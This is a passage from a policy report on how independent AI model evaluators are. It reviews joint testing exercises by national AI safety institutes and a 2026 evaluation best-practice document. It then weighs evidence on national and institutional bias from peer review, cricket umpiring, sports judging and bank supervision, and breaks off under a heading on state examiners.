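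Kenya took on more of the design but still has no documented model runs. In the second exercise, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents would use. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and had them scored under its own framework. Four members without a leading role in the third exercise contributed substantially to its design, and of these only Kenya did not also run models. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence as nil in the second exercise and minimal in the third.

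Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Canada may have preferred to provide language experts, and so may Kenya. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published documents can't show whether a member chose its role or had no alternative. A report may also leave out work that a member did. The pilot's record names only the three leaders, so the others' contributions are unknown.

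They argue convincingly that taking part in an evaluation does not make an evaluator independent, though this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. The ratings for Kenya, however, seem a little harsh. When human markers disagreed with the automated judge in the second exercise, the human verdict overrode the judge's, so Kenyan markers had the final say on individual answers in Kiswahili. Kenya could also have repeated that exercise without asking Singapore, if it had the computing power, because the prompts and both models were publicly available.

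The marking rules are better evidence for the claim. In the second exercise, one model gave useful details for making fake videos of a public figure, along with a warning against doing so. Canada's Cantonese marker recorded the answer as acceptable because Singapore's guide required it, but called the guide's definition of "acceptable" questionable. The marker was foreign to both developers and had an independent opinion, but that opinion did not affect the score.

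Kenya is also among the members with the least reason to favour any developer, since it has no frontier company. By the usual meaning of neutrality, it would be an excellent evaluator of an American or French model, but in these exercises it had less control over the tests than almost any other member.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network has since turned to writing guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first best-practice document, and they plan to cover AI agents next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is aimed at outside evaluators and deals mainly with capability tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift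 studies and tests of how a model tends to behave.

Much of its advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should use the same marking rules for every model, check automated judges against human ones, and run each question several times. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions they report on. They should also keep full logs and record every change and the reason for it.

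The document sets no conditions on an evaluator's independence, ownership, conflicts of interest or nationality, so a developer's own subsidiary could fully comply with it. The record-keeping would still help to expose favouritism, but only if outsiders can read the logs. They could then see, for example, if an evaluator had tried forty prompts on one model and two on another. Canada's institute argued for wide disclosure, except of dangerous material such as details of biological weapons, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the country's industry department (ISED).

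One piece of advice could bias evaluators towards the developer's view. The advice is to check that early results broadly match the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and to investigate large differences, in order to catch faults in how a model is running. This is good practice, and CAISI did something similar with GLM-5.2. But if evaluators investigate only the results that disagree with the developer's, they will tend to miss errors that bring their results into line with the developer's.

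### Foreign on paper

A multinational team could easily satisfy a nationality rule while one institute decided the result. If a rule required an American model to have evaluators from at least five other countries, CAISI could still choose the tasks, run the model on its own computers, write the marking guide and analyse the scores, while five foreign institutes translated prompts and marked answers. All six would appear as authors. The second exercise's language tests worked much like this, except that Singapore's institute was in charge, and it had no obvious reason to favour either developer.

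A country can also influence a joint test through the tools it supplies, even if it is not on the list of members. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the hacking tests used CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark and the agents CAISI had built for it, along with Inspect, Britain's testing software. Nobody has suggested that either country tampered with these tools, and others can inspect the code. But a choice CAISI made about how to set up a hacking test would have affected the results even though no American was on the team.

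Giving one institute control is often sensible. If every member had tested in its own way, the results would have varied as the pilot's reading scores did, and nobody could have compared results in Kiswahili with those in Korean. The euro area's bank supervisors likewise put several nationalities on one team and follow common rules. A nationality rule for AI would do more good if it specified what the foreign evaluator must be able to do. At least one foreign institute would need to be able to run the model itself, change the set-up when it suspected the shared one was missing something, and publish its own score even if the lead institute disagreed. Adan and colleagues recommend similar terms for future joint tests: direct access for every participant, responsibility for at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and the right to publish separately.

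Those terms are easy to grant for a model that anyone can download. For an unreleased model, a developer worried about leaks would probably prefer that a single institute run the tests and send the model's answers to the others for grading, the arrangement that gives the foreign members the least control.

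## Peer review: country and institution as sources of bias

Government institutes have tested too few AI models for anyone to measure whether they favour their own country's developers. Scientific journals have a much longer record, with hundreds of thousands of expert judgements, and the countries where the reviewer and author work are usually known. Reviewers favour papers from their own country, by about five percentage points in a large study that compared reviewers of the same paper. Several experiments found a larger advantage for famous institutions or authors, though others found no effect.

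In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few experts whether it should accept a paper. Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Under double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. AI evaluation is less blind than either, because the evaluator and developer normally know each other's identity.

### Why an acceptance gap doesn't prove bias

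*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances*. *Science* accepted 8.3% of manuscripts from authors in the United States or Canada and 2.5% of those from authors in China. Acceptance rates also differed by institution, from 11.6% for the most prestigious fifth to 3.4% for the bottom two fifths.

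Fair reviewers could produce gaps like these. Suppose American authors submit 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve publication, and Chinese authors submit 3,000, of which 150 do. Fair reviewers would accept 10% of the American papers and 5% of the Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues think something similar may have happened at *Science*, because China used to pay bounties for publication in leading journals, which gave authors a reason to submit papers that had little chance of acceptance. But authors with Chinese surnames who worked in the United States also did worse than their colleagues, and Chinese bounties don't easily explain that. Neither comparison controls for the quality of the papers.

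Three kinds of favour could produce such a gap. Reviewers may prefer papers from their own country, which is home-country bias. Reviewers everywhere, including Chinese ones, may think better of American papers because American science has high status. Or they may favour prestigious institutions such as Harvard, regardless of country, which is affiliation bias. Replacing home reviewers with foreign ones would remove only the home-country bias.

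Comparing reviewers of the same paper can isolate home-country bias. Suppose reviewers from country A add *a* points to papers from A, and reviewers from country B add *b* points to papers from B. For each paper, the gap is the average score from A's reviewers minus the average score from B's reviewers. The gap on a paper from A, minus the gap on a paper from B, is *a* + *b*, the two countries' combined home-country bias. The quality of the papers cancels out, and so do any points *s* that all reviewers add to papers from A because of the country's reputation. The same subtraction could separate national bias from differences in method in the institutes' joint tests.

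Measuring *s* requires a different design, one that hides the country from reviewers or changes it. Otherwise, a real difference in quality between the two countries' papers would look exactly like *s*.

### Reviewers from the author's own country

Link's 1998 study covered every original manuscript submitted to the journal *Gastroenterology* in 1995 and 1996. American and foreign reviewers gave foreign manuscripts similar ratings. Both groups rated American manuscripts higher, but American reviewers did so by a wider margin. The extra margin looks like home-country bias, while the preference both groups shared could reflect either the status or the quality of American work. However, editors chose the reviewers and may have sent the better American papers to Americans.

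*Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?* (2019) examines F1000, a publisher that reveals its reviewers' names. In 16 of the 20 countries with the most articles, reviewers showed some tendency to judge their compatriots' work more favourably. Reviewers who sign their reports may be reluctant to offend someone they could meet at a national conference.

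The best evidence comes from *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*. Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy obtained data on 204,718 submissions to 60 science and engineering journals. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript, adjusting for how strict each reviewer usually was, and counted a review as positive unless it recommended rejection. Reviewers from the author's own country were positive 4.78 percentage points more often than other reviewers (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.78).

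Authors from both rich and poor countries benefited from having a compatriot as a reviewer, but authors from poor countries were much less likely to get one. About 30% of American authors' reviewers were American, while authors from the poorest group of countries got a compatriot less than 3% of the time. If the bias is the same size everywhere, it raises an American author's chance of a positive review by about 1.4 percentage points on average, and the chance for an author from the poorest group by about 0.1. AI evaluation has a similar imbalance, since most independent evaluators are in the United States and Britain.

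Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, found almost no home-country bias in 239,521 ratings on H1 Connect, a service where experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. A shared country added only 0.06 points on this three-point scale. But the experts choose which papers to recommend, and the scale has no rating for a bad paper. An expert could favour compatriots by recommending more of their papers, and this would not show up in the ratings.

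Ward and colleagues found much bigger differences between individual judges. Differences in how severe the judges were overall accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the papers accounted for 18%. When they also allowed for judges valuing different qualities in a paper, such as novelty or usefulness for teaching, the judges accounted for 61% of the variation and the papers and their journals for 7%. The choice of judge therefore matters much more to an author than the judge's country.

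None of these studies can show which reviewers were right about a paper. Compatriots may be too kind, or they may understand the work better because they share its methods and interests. Foreign reviewers could be too harsh because they don't share them.

In *Lack of Peer Reviewer Diversity Advantages Authors from Wealthier Countries* (2024), an early version of their study, Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy concluded that hiding authors' names reduced reviewers' favouritism toward their compatriots to a statistically insignificant level, and they recommended anonymity as a remedy. They reversed this conclusion in a 2025 poster, which reported that anonymity reduced the favouritism by 0.67 points, a statistically insignificant change (*p* = 0.07), and recommended recruiting reviewers from more countries. If reviewers still favour compatriots when they can't see who wrote a paper, either they have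 guessed, or they share the author's ideas about what good work looks like. Anonymity doesn't help with shared ideas, but adding a reviewer who was trained in another country might.

### American papers under foreign and domestic eyes

*Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (Ross et al., 2006) examined abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association's annual meeting before and after it switched from open to blinded review. The association accepted 40.8% of American abstracts and 22.6% of foreign ones under open review, and 33.4% and 23.7% under blinded review, so the gap shrank from about 18 points to 10. Unless something else changed between the two periods, about half the original gap depended on reviewers knowing where the work came from. The remaining 10 points could reflect quality, or clues to origin such as the standard of English.

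These figures don't show whether reviewers were favouring their own country or deferring to American prestige. If most reviewers were American, national favouritism could explain the result. If the foreign reviewers showed the same preference, prestige would be a better explanation, and recruiting more foreign reviewers would have done little to reduce the bias.

In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract and randomly varied where its authors supposedly worked: a leading American university, a lesser American one, or a comparable university in a country with lower scientific status. The ratings barely differed, and across all disciplines the 99% confidence intervals ruled out an effect larger than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

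This is a strong null result for what it tested, but the raters had nothing at stake and only about 7% of the scientists invited took part. People who judge by prestige may also have been less likely to answer a survey from two Danish universities. Nielsen and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments by Harris and colleagues, which found small and inconsistent effects. English clinicians rated research slightly higher when it seemed to come from a rich country. American public health researchers did so for only one abstract out of four, and only when asked if they would refer it to a colleague.

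Blank (1991) randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Foreign authors did better when reviewers could see who they were, which is the opposite of what national bias would produce.

### Famous institutions and authors

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the most useful experiment for comparing countries with institutions as sources of bias. Almost every one of the computer science conference's 500 papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. The experimenters used the blinded pair's scores as a measure of quality, then tested whether the other pair favoured certain papers more than their quality would predict.

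Having an author from a top company multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 2.10, compared with 1.63 for a famous author and 1.58 for an author from a top university. Having a reviewer from the same country multiplied the odds by only 1.15, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.56), and being American made practically no difference. The "top companies" were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, so reviewers favoured some firms that now build frontier models. Two of the three experimenters worked at Google, so the bias they reported helped their employer.

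Reviewers in this experiment bid for the papers they wanted, so papers were not assigned at random. Those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies. A Google paper may therefore have gone to a reviewer who already admired Google's work. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods, but it also lists several studies that found similar favour for famous authors and institutions.

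Huber and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect using one finance paper, written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name. All of them reviewed the same paper, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. But the study tested only one paper, and a Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than most institutional affiliations.

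Prestige also mattered at the heart meeting. Among abstracts from American universities and hospitals, Ross and colleagues found that blinding narrowed the gap between prestigious institutions and the rest from 18.7 points to 9.8. The gap between American and foreign abstracts narrowed by almost the same amount.

Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied a milder remedy. The publisher of the journals in the Zumel Dumlao study encouraged authors to remove their names but didn't check whether they had. Low-prestige authors then got 2.4% more positive reviews and 5.6% more acceptances, even though many authors ignored the request. At this publisher, anonymity reduced favouritism toward prestigious authors, but its effect on own-country favouritism was too small to detect.

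Other results are less encouraging for blinding. Fisher and colleagues found in 1994 that 46% of blinded reviewers correctly guessed who had written a paper, and that blinded reviewers gave better scores to authors with longer publication records. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* describes a field experiment in which every submission went through both kinds of review. Most of the papers rated highest under one system missed the top group under the other. In Blank's experiment, authors at the best and worst institutions each did about as well with blinding as without it.

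### When the reviewer knows the applicant

Personal ties are a narrower form of affiliation bias. Wennerås and Wold's (1997) study of applications for Swedish medical research fellowships is best known for its finding on sex discrimination. According to *Bias Amplification in Gender, Gender Identity, and Geographical Affiliation*, women had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. Wennerås and Wold also found that applicants with a tie to a committee member scored higher than their publications would predict. The rules barred that member from scoring the applicant, so the extra points must have come from other committee members.

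Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications. The disadvantage for women had disappeared, but applicants with ties to the committee still did about 15% better, a figure that *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* also cites. The committee members and applicants mostly worked in the same country, so a nationality rule that brought in foreign reviewers might well have helped by breaking up a small professional circle. A reviewer from another Swedish city with no friends on the committee could have done the same.

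### National and institutional effects side by side

The studies report their results in different units, so the table converts the odds from Tomkins and colleagues into percentage points for a paper that would otherwise have an even chance of a favourable review.

| Source of favour | Study | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from the same country | Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy | 5 | 4 to 6 |
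| Reviewer from the same country | Tomkins and colleagues | 3 | −8 to 15 |
| Top university | Tomkins and colleagues | 11 | 2 to 20 |
| Famous author | Tomkins and colleagues | 12 | 1 to 22 |
| Top company | Tomkins and colleagues | 18 | 7 to 27 |

The two estimates of own-country favour agree well, although they come from different fields and methods. The institutional effects look two to four times as large, but their intervals are wide, and an effect of five points for a top university would fit the data. Nielsen and colleagues' null result is another reason for caution. Institutional favour seems to vary a lot with the setting, from none in a low-stakes survey to a large amount at a competitive conference.

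The heart-meeting results don't fit this ranking, because knowing the country mattered there about as much as knowing the institution. But those results don't separate reviewers' favour for their own country from American prestige, and only own-country favour is relevant to a nationality rule.

### Applying this to AI evaluators

An American evaluator testing an OpenAI model could show all three kinds of favour at once, because the model is American, American AI has high status, and OpenAI is famous. If evaluators behave like peer reviewers, replacing the American with a Briton would remove only the favour for one's own country, which experiments have found to be small more consistently than the other two.

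Evaluators usually know whose model they are testing, because they negotiate access with the developer, read its internal documents and sometimes work in its offices. But they could hide the developer's identity from the people who mark the answers. One team would run the tests, remove names from the transcripts, mix in answers from other developers' models and pass them all to the markers. Markers would sometimes recognise a model's style, as reviewers in Fisher's study recognised authors, but the results from Smirnova and colleagues suggest that even partial anonymity can reduce prestige bias. The evidence that it would reduce national bias is much weaker.

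Many AI tests produce a number, and a hacking attempt either succeeds or fails whatever the evaluator thinks of the developer. This leaves less room for favouritism than judging whether a paper is "exceptional". But evaluators still decide how hard to push a model, which failures to blame on a faulty test, whether the results add up to a serious risk, and which models deserve weeks of expert attention after the quick automated tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the most prestigious institutions' advantage at *Science* was about three times as large when editors screened manuscripts as it was after outside experts had reviewed them. They suggest that experts may look harder at the work itself, or that the screening had already changed the mix of papers. If the first explanation is right, bias towards a respected developer is more likely to affect an AI evaluator's early decision about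 whether to keep investigating its model than the final score.

The small number of evaluators makes bias hard to detect. A study of yes-or-no verdicts would need about 1,700 from home evaluators and as many from foreign ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a home-country effect of 4.78 points at the usual significance threshold. Nobody will have that many independent verdicts on frontier models soon.

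Peer reviewers also don't face some of the pressures that AI evaluators do. A physicist who rejects a compatriot's paper doesn't risk government pressure, and foreign reviewers don't need permission from the author's government to see the paper. The five-point figure measures the ordinary preferences of people who are mostly free to say what they think. It could badly understate the bias when a government wants a particular answer. It also can't show how a rival state's evaluators would behave, because the studies group all foreign reviewers together.

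For ordinary bias, though, the peer-review evidence favours writing the rules on ties to developers first. Evaluators should disclose past jobs, friendships and shared offices as well as money, and markers should work blind where they can. The Swedish grants suggest that recusing only the conflicted person isn't enough if close colleagues still do the scoring. A national rule could come second. The evidence supports adding an evaluator from another country more than excluding the home one, whose familiarity with the work may explain part of what looks like favouritism.

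## Cricket umpires and sports judges: a neutral-nationality rule tested

The peer-review studies measure how much reviewers favour their compatriots, but none tests a rule that excludes compatriots. International cricket adopted such a rule in two steps, replacing first one home umpire and then both with neutral umpires. Umpires' decisions clearly favoured home teams when both umpires came from the host country, and this advantage shrank as neutral umpires replaced them. Much of the improvement may have come from the first step. When home umpires returned in 2020, under much closer scrutiny, researchers found no sign of the old favouritism.

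### From two home umpires to two neutral ones

In a Test match between two national cricket teams, two on-field umpires take turns making decisions. Until 1994 both normally came from the host country. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Fernando and George, 2022) recounts that in 1986 Pakistan's captain, Imran Khan, insisted on two Indian umpires for a match in Lahore because he was irritated that people credited his team's home record to biased umpires. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, required one neutral umpire, from neither team's country, in 1994 and two in 2002.

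Leg before wicket (LBW) is one of the most contentious decisions in cricket. When the ball hits a batter's leg, the umpire has a few seconds to judge whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the wooden posts behind the batter. If so, and if some other conditions hold, the batter is out.

Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015), in *Home bias in officiating*, counted these decisions in 1,000 Tests played between January 1986 and July 2012. The matches had 3,601 innings (an innings is one team's turn to bat).

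| Umpires | Tests | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, away team | Home team's advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The last column comes from a negative binomial regression, a method for small counts. It adjusts for the length of the innings, the strength of both teams, the host country and the umpires' experience. With two home umpires, home teams had about 19% fewer LBWs. That is one fewer LBW every three or four innings, although the paper describes it as roughly one fewer per innings.

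Home teams also know the local pitches, so they may be better at avoiding LBWs. Sacheti and colleagues reply that this advantage should be about the same under all three arrangements, so any difference between them must come from the umpires. But other things changed too. Broadcasters began showing ball-tracking graphics in 2001. In 2002 the Council moved umpires onto an Elite Panel, from which it could drop poor performers, and from 2008 players could challenge some decisions by video.

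The regression controls for time period and video challenges. The pattern held when Sacheti and colleagues added separate trends for each country and team, and when they compared only innings from the same match. It lost statistical significance when they measured LBWs as a share of all dismissals, which they attribute to biased umpires lowering both LBWs and total dismissals. No adjustment can fully separate the effect of the second neutral umpire from that of the Elite Panel, because both were introduced in the same year. The overall change from two home umpires to two neutral ones is statistically significant, but the margins of error are too wide to show how much each step contributed.

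### What a neutral colleague changes

Fernando and George object that this method mixes the effect of the rule with everything else that affected visiting teams over the period. They compared Tests with one-day internationals, a shorter form of the game that kept two home umpires after 1994. Relative to those matches, one neutral umpire in a Test meant 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors. Dismissals that leave the umpire little discretion, such as a catch in the outfield, did not change, which suggests that the umpires rather than the players had changed their behaviour.

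Fernando and George then used ball-by-ball commentary to work out which umpire had made each LBW decision. Home umpires working together gave 14% more LBWs against visitors than against their own team. When the same umpires worked with a neutral colleague, the difference almost disappeared. Adding a second neutral umpire in 2002 brought no detectable further improvement. That result is less certain, because the one-day rules changed at about the same time and there was no longer a good comparison group. When they put both reforms into one calculation, even the effect of the first was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

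They attribute the effect to social pressure. An umpire who had just worked with a neutral colleague was no fairer in the next match. The effect was larger when the neutral umpire was senior and when the two had not worked together before. Match referees watched from off the field and sent the Council performance scores that affected umpires' careers, but they had no detectable effect on bias.

The cause of home umpires' bias is less clear. Sacheti and colleagues found most of the favouritism in the last two innings, when crowds are usually smaller but a decision is more likely to settle the match. They therefore blame partiality more than the crowd. Fernando and George found that home umpires were harder on visitors at weekends, when crowds are larger. Partiality and crowds could both play a part, and a neutral colleague reduced the weekend effect too.

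This is a new reason to add a foreign AI evaluator to a home one. Besides catching what the home evaluator missed or suppressed, the foreign one might make it more honest. That seems most likely if the foreign team sat with the home team while they ran the tests and decided which failures to report. The foreign team might have less effect if it only received the files, and Fernando and George ask whether a colleague on a video call exerts the same pressure. Their finding on new colleagues is also a problem for evaluators in London and San Francisco, because many of them know each other well.

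### Home umpires return under scrutiny

In June 2020 the Council allowed home umpires again because the pandemic had made travel difficult. It gave each team an extra video challenge to remove any perception of bias, according to ESPNcricinfo's *Non-neutral umpires, other Covid-19 regulations to remain in place until July*. Video review projects where the ball would have gone, so outsiders can check an LBW decision afterwards, much as they can repeat a test on an open-weight AI model.

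Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton (2024), in *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?*, compared 90 Tests from before the switch from neutral to home umpires with 63 from after it. Home teams averaged 1.28 LBWs an innings under neutral umpires and 1.42 under home umpires, while away teams went from 1.60 to 1.46. Home umpires also seemed stricter with their own side in very close cases, where the projection falls within its margin of error and the umpire's original decision stands. In innings with at least one challenge, the average number of these decisions against home batters rose from 0.21 to 0.47, compared with a rise from 0.21 to 0.32 for visitors. Chowdhury and colleagues think the umpires knew about their predecessors' reputation and overcompensated.

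The evidence of overcompensation is weak. The change in LBWs was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level once the researchers controlled for the number of challenges. The Council had also banned bowlers from using saliva to shine the ball, which may have hurt home bowlers more because they knew better how to exploit local conditions. Still, in the data, home umpires no longer gave their own teams a visible advantage.

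The study also complicates the earlier results, because home teams under neutral umpires between 2017 and 2020 suffered 26% fewer LBWs than visitors after adjustment, a larger gap than Sacheti and colleagues had found under two home umpires. Neutral umpires may have been giving in to home crowds, or home teams may have been playing better, so a gap in LBWs doesn't measure national bias by itself. The case for neutral umpires rests on how the gap changed when the rule did, which makes the comparison with one-day matches more convincing than the sequence of three periods.

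Some players still distrusted home umpires. In April 2022, after video review overturned two decisions against Bangladesh's bowlers in South Africa, Bangladesh's Shakib Al Hasan called for neutral umpires to return. Wisden's *Shakib Al Hasan calls for neutral umpires to return* notes that an ESPNcricinfo investigation had found no bias towards home teams in matches with home umpires. The Council's chairman soon confirmed that neutral umpires would return, as East Coast Radio's *ICC to re-introduce neutral umpires soon* reported. A foreign official can therefore add credibility even where a home official is just as fair. Similarly, statistics showing that an AI evaluator is fair may not help much if a government will never believe an evaluator from a rival developer's country.

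Video officials can also be biased. In a professional rugby league with teams from several countries, the on-field referee's nationality made no difference to penalties or results, according to *Official bias and match results in the United Rugby Championship* (2025). But away teams received more sanctions when the official watching the replays came from the home team's country.

### National favour on judging panels

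In skating, ski jumping and gymnastics, several judges score the same performance, so researchers can compare the score from an athlete's compatriot with the other judges' scores. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 publications. In the studies with comparable figures, judges raised their compatriots' scores by 13% to 50% of the typical standard deviation between judges' scores for the same performance.

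Heiniger and Mercier, whose work Braeunig summarises, found that gymnastics judges favoured compatriots in artistic, aerobic and rhythmic events, but found no such bias in acrobatic or trampoline events. They also found that judges marked down gymnasts ranked close to a compatriot, but only in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, where the penalty was just 5% to 7% of a standard deviation. This small penalty is mildly reassuring about rival evaluators, such as CAISI when it tests Chinese models. But CAISI chooses which tests to run and publish, so it has more discretion than a gymnastics judge, who has to score the routine in front of everyone.

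When a judge favours an athlete from their own country, the other judges on the panel may offset that favour or add to it. The economist Eric Zitzewitz compared ski jumping and figure skating in 2006. In ski jumping, the other judges partly offset the favour by giving the athlete lower scores, but in figure skating they gave higher scores too, as one would expect if judges were trading votes. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), Zitzewitz attributes only 25% to 30% of the skater's total advantage to the compatriot judge, and the rest to judges of other nationalities.

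Later research on ski jumping found less reaction from the other judges. Krumer and colleagues examined about 15,000 jumps and confirmed that judges favour compatriots, but the other judges did not score those jumpers differently, according to the abstract in Gymnastics Coaching's *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022). In dressage, Sandberg found that judges favoured the compatriots of their fellow judges. Fernando and George suggest that this is because dressage encourages judges to agree, whereas cricket umpires decide alone. If they are right, AI institutes that must sign a joint report could adopt a colleague's bias instead of correcting it. Each institute should record its own verdict before they discuss a common one.

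Judges from third countries may also have loyalties. Braeunig cites several studies that found Cold War blocs in figure skating, in which judges favoured skaters from allied countries. A rule that excluded only compatriots would have allowed those judges, just as a rule that excluded only Americans would allow a British evaluator for an American model.

Who appoints the judges also seems to matter. Zitzewitz found that skating's national federations tended to pick the judges who had favoured their compatriots most, while ski jumping's international federation picked those who had done so least. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes him as saying that ski-jumping judges showed less favour in minor competitions, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics, while skating judges showed more, possibly because of pressure from their federations. An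 international panel of AI evaluators could develop the same bias as skating panels if each government nominated its own members.

### Exclude, dilute or publish

Sports bodies have tried to limit judges' bias toward their own countries in three ways: excluding judges who share a competitor's nationality, adding more judges to the panel so that those judges can be outvoted, and publishing each judge's scores so that others can monitor the judging.

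Excluding compatriots has the most direct evidence behind it, because umpires' decisions changed after cricket introduced neutral umpires. But the rule doesn't remove pressure that affects all officials. Sacheti and colleagues cite a study of European football's Champions League in which home teams kept their advantage even with neutral referees. Fernando and George also found signs that cricket's rule did less to correct bias towards white home teams, since most of the neutral umpires were also white.

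A larger panel dilutes a compatriot's bias only if the other judges don't inflate the score too. Suppose a compatriot on a panel of nine adds 3 points to a skater's score. If the other eight score honestly, the average rises by a third of a point. If each of them adds 1 point as part of a vote trade, the average rises by 1.2 points, and the compatriot accounts for 27% of the increase, close to what Zitzewitz found in skating. In ski jumping, where there is little sign of vote trading, Lyngstad and colleagues (2020) judged national bias too small to affect results much. A larger panel is also more likely to include a compatriot. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, skating expanded its panels from an average of about eight judges to eleven, and the share of competitors with a compatriot on the panel rose from 53% to 69%.

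The same scandal led to a test of the third remedy in reverse, when the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score so that a judge could secretly break a corrupt deal. Zitzewitz could no longer identify the compatriot's score, so he compared each skater's average scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The benefit of having a compatriot there was about 20% larger after the change than before. The increase was not statistically significant, but the panels had also grown, which should have made the effect smaller. The union began identifying each judge's scores again in the 2016–17 season.

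Publishing the scores at least makes it possible to detect bias. Zitzewitz calculates that bias as large as skating's would show up in as few as 20 to 25 performances. The Union suspended two Chinese judges on suspicion of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics, and Dumoulin and Mercier cite the case in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* as a reason for better statistical monitoring. It is less certain that monitoring prevents bias. Cricket's match referees had no detectable effect on it, but home umpires showed no favouritism once every viewer could see the ball's projected path. Public checks may work better than private performance reports, but too much else changed during the pandemic to prove this.

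AI institutes could publish individual scores with little effort and without excluding anyone. They would also have to name the models beside the scores, which they did not do in the later joint exercises.

### Why cricket could afford the rule

A neutral umpire stands where a home umpire would and sees the same ball. No government has to give permission, and watching a batter closely doesn't expose any secrets. In the worked example's terms, neutral and home umpires detect equally well, so replacing a home umpire who suppresses anything is an improvement. A foreign AI evaluator often has worse access than a domestic one, so the same replacement could do harm.

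Cricket also had a supply of umpires and one body with the authority to assign them. Twelve countries play Tests, so a neutral umpire can always come from at least ten of them, though skill isn't spread evenly. Bangladesh had no umpire on the Elite Panel in early 2021, and even during the pandemic a neutral umpire, Richard Illingworth, officiated there. Some commentators have wanted home umpires back, arguing that excluding them keeps good umpires out of big matches. AI evaluators aren't spread across countries in this way, and no international body can send one into a developer's offices.

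## Bank and audit supervisors from outside the home country

Bank and audit supervisors work more like AI evaluators than cricket umpires do. They read confidential records, rely on the firm to explain them, and may deal with the same people for years, whereas an umpire judges a ball that everyone can watch. Capture is more likely in the supervisors' conditions, so a supervisor from further away might do better. The more distant supervisors were stricter in American and German banking, though researchers disagree about whether capture is the reason. American inspectors also seem to have improved audits abroad, but they got into China only after Congress threatened to shut Chinese companies out of American stock markets.

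### American banks with alternating examiners

An American bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A 1994 law meant to reduce red tape led the two to take turns examining most small banks, every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the rotation followed a set schedule, banks could not choose which of the two examined them next. Without it, a gap in ratings might only mean that weak banks had chosen lenient supervisors, since banks can normally pick a supervisor by picking a charter.

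Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Examiners look at capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium or hold up a merger.

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
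| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners ("almost twice" in the paper's wording). The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Ratings tended to get worse at a federal examination and then partly recover at the next state one, so the two supervisors were reversing each other's rating changes. Home and foreign AI evaluators who took turns could also end up reversing each other's judgments.

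Banks also behaved differently under federal examiners, holding more capital, acknowledging more bad loans and reporting lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for stricter supervision.

The rotation is a good test of distance but not of nationality, since both sets of examiners were American. It covered only banks already rated 1 or 2, and most were tiny, with average assets of $95 million in one group and $160 million in the other. An examiner who is willing to downgrade a small-town bank might still hesitate to mark down a company that the whole country's growth depends on. The researchers also weren't entirely disinterested, since two of the four worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the association of state supervisors, sent them comments on an early draft.

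### Why the state examiners were more lenient

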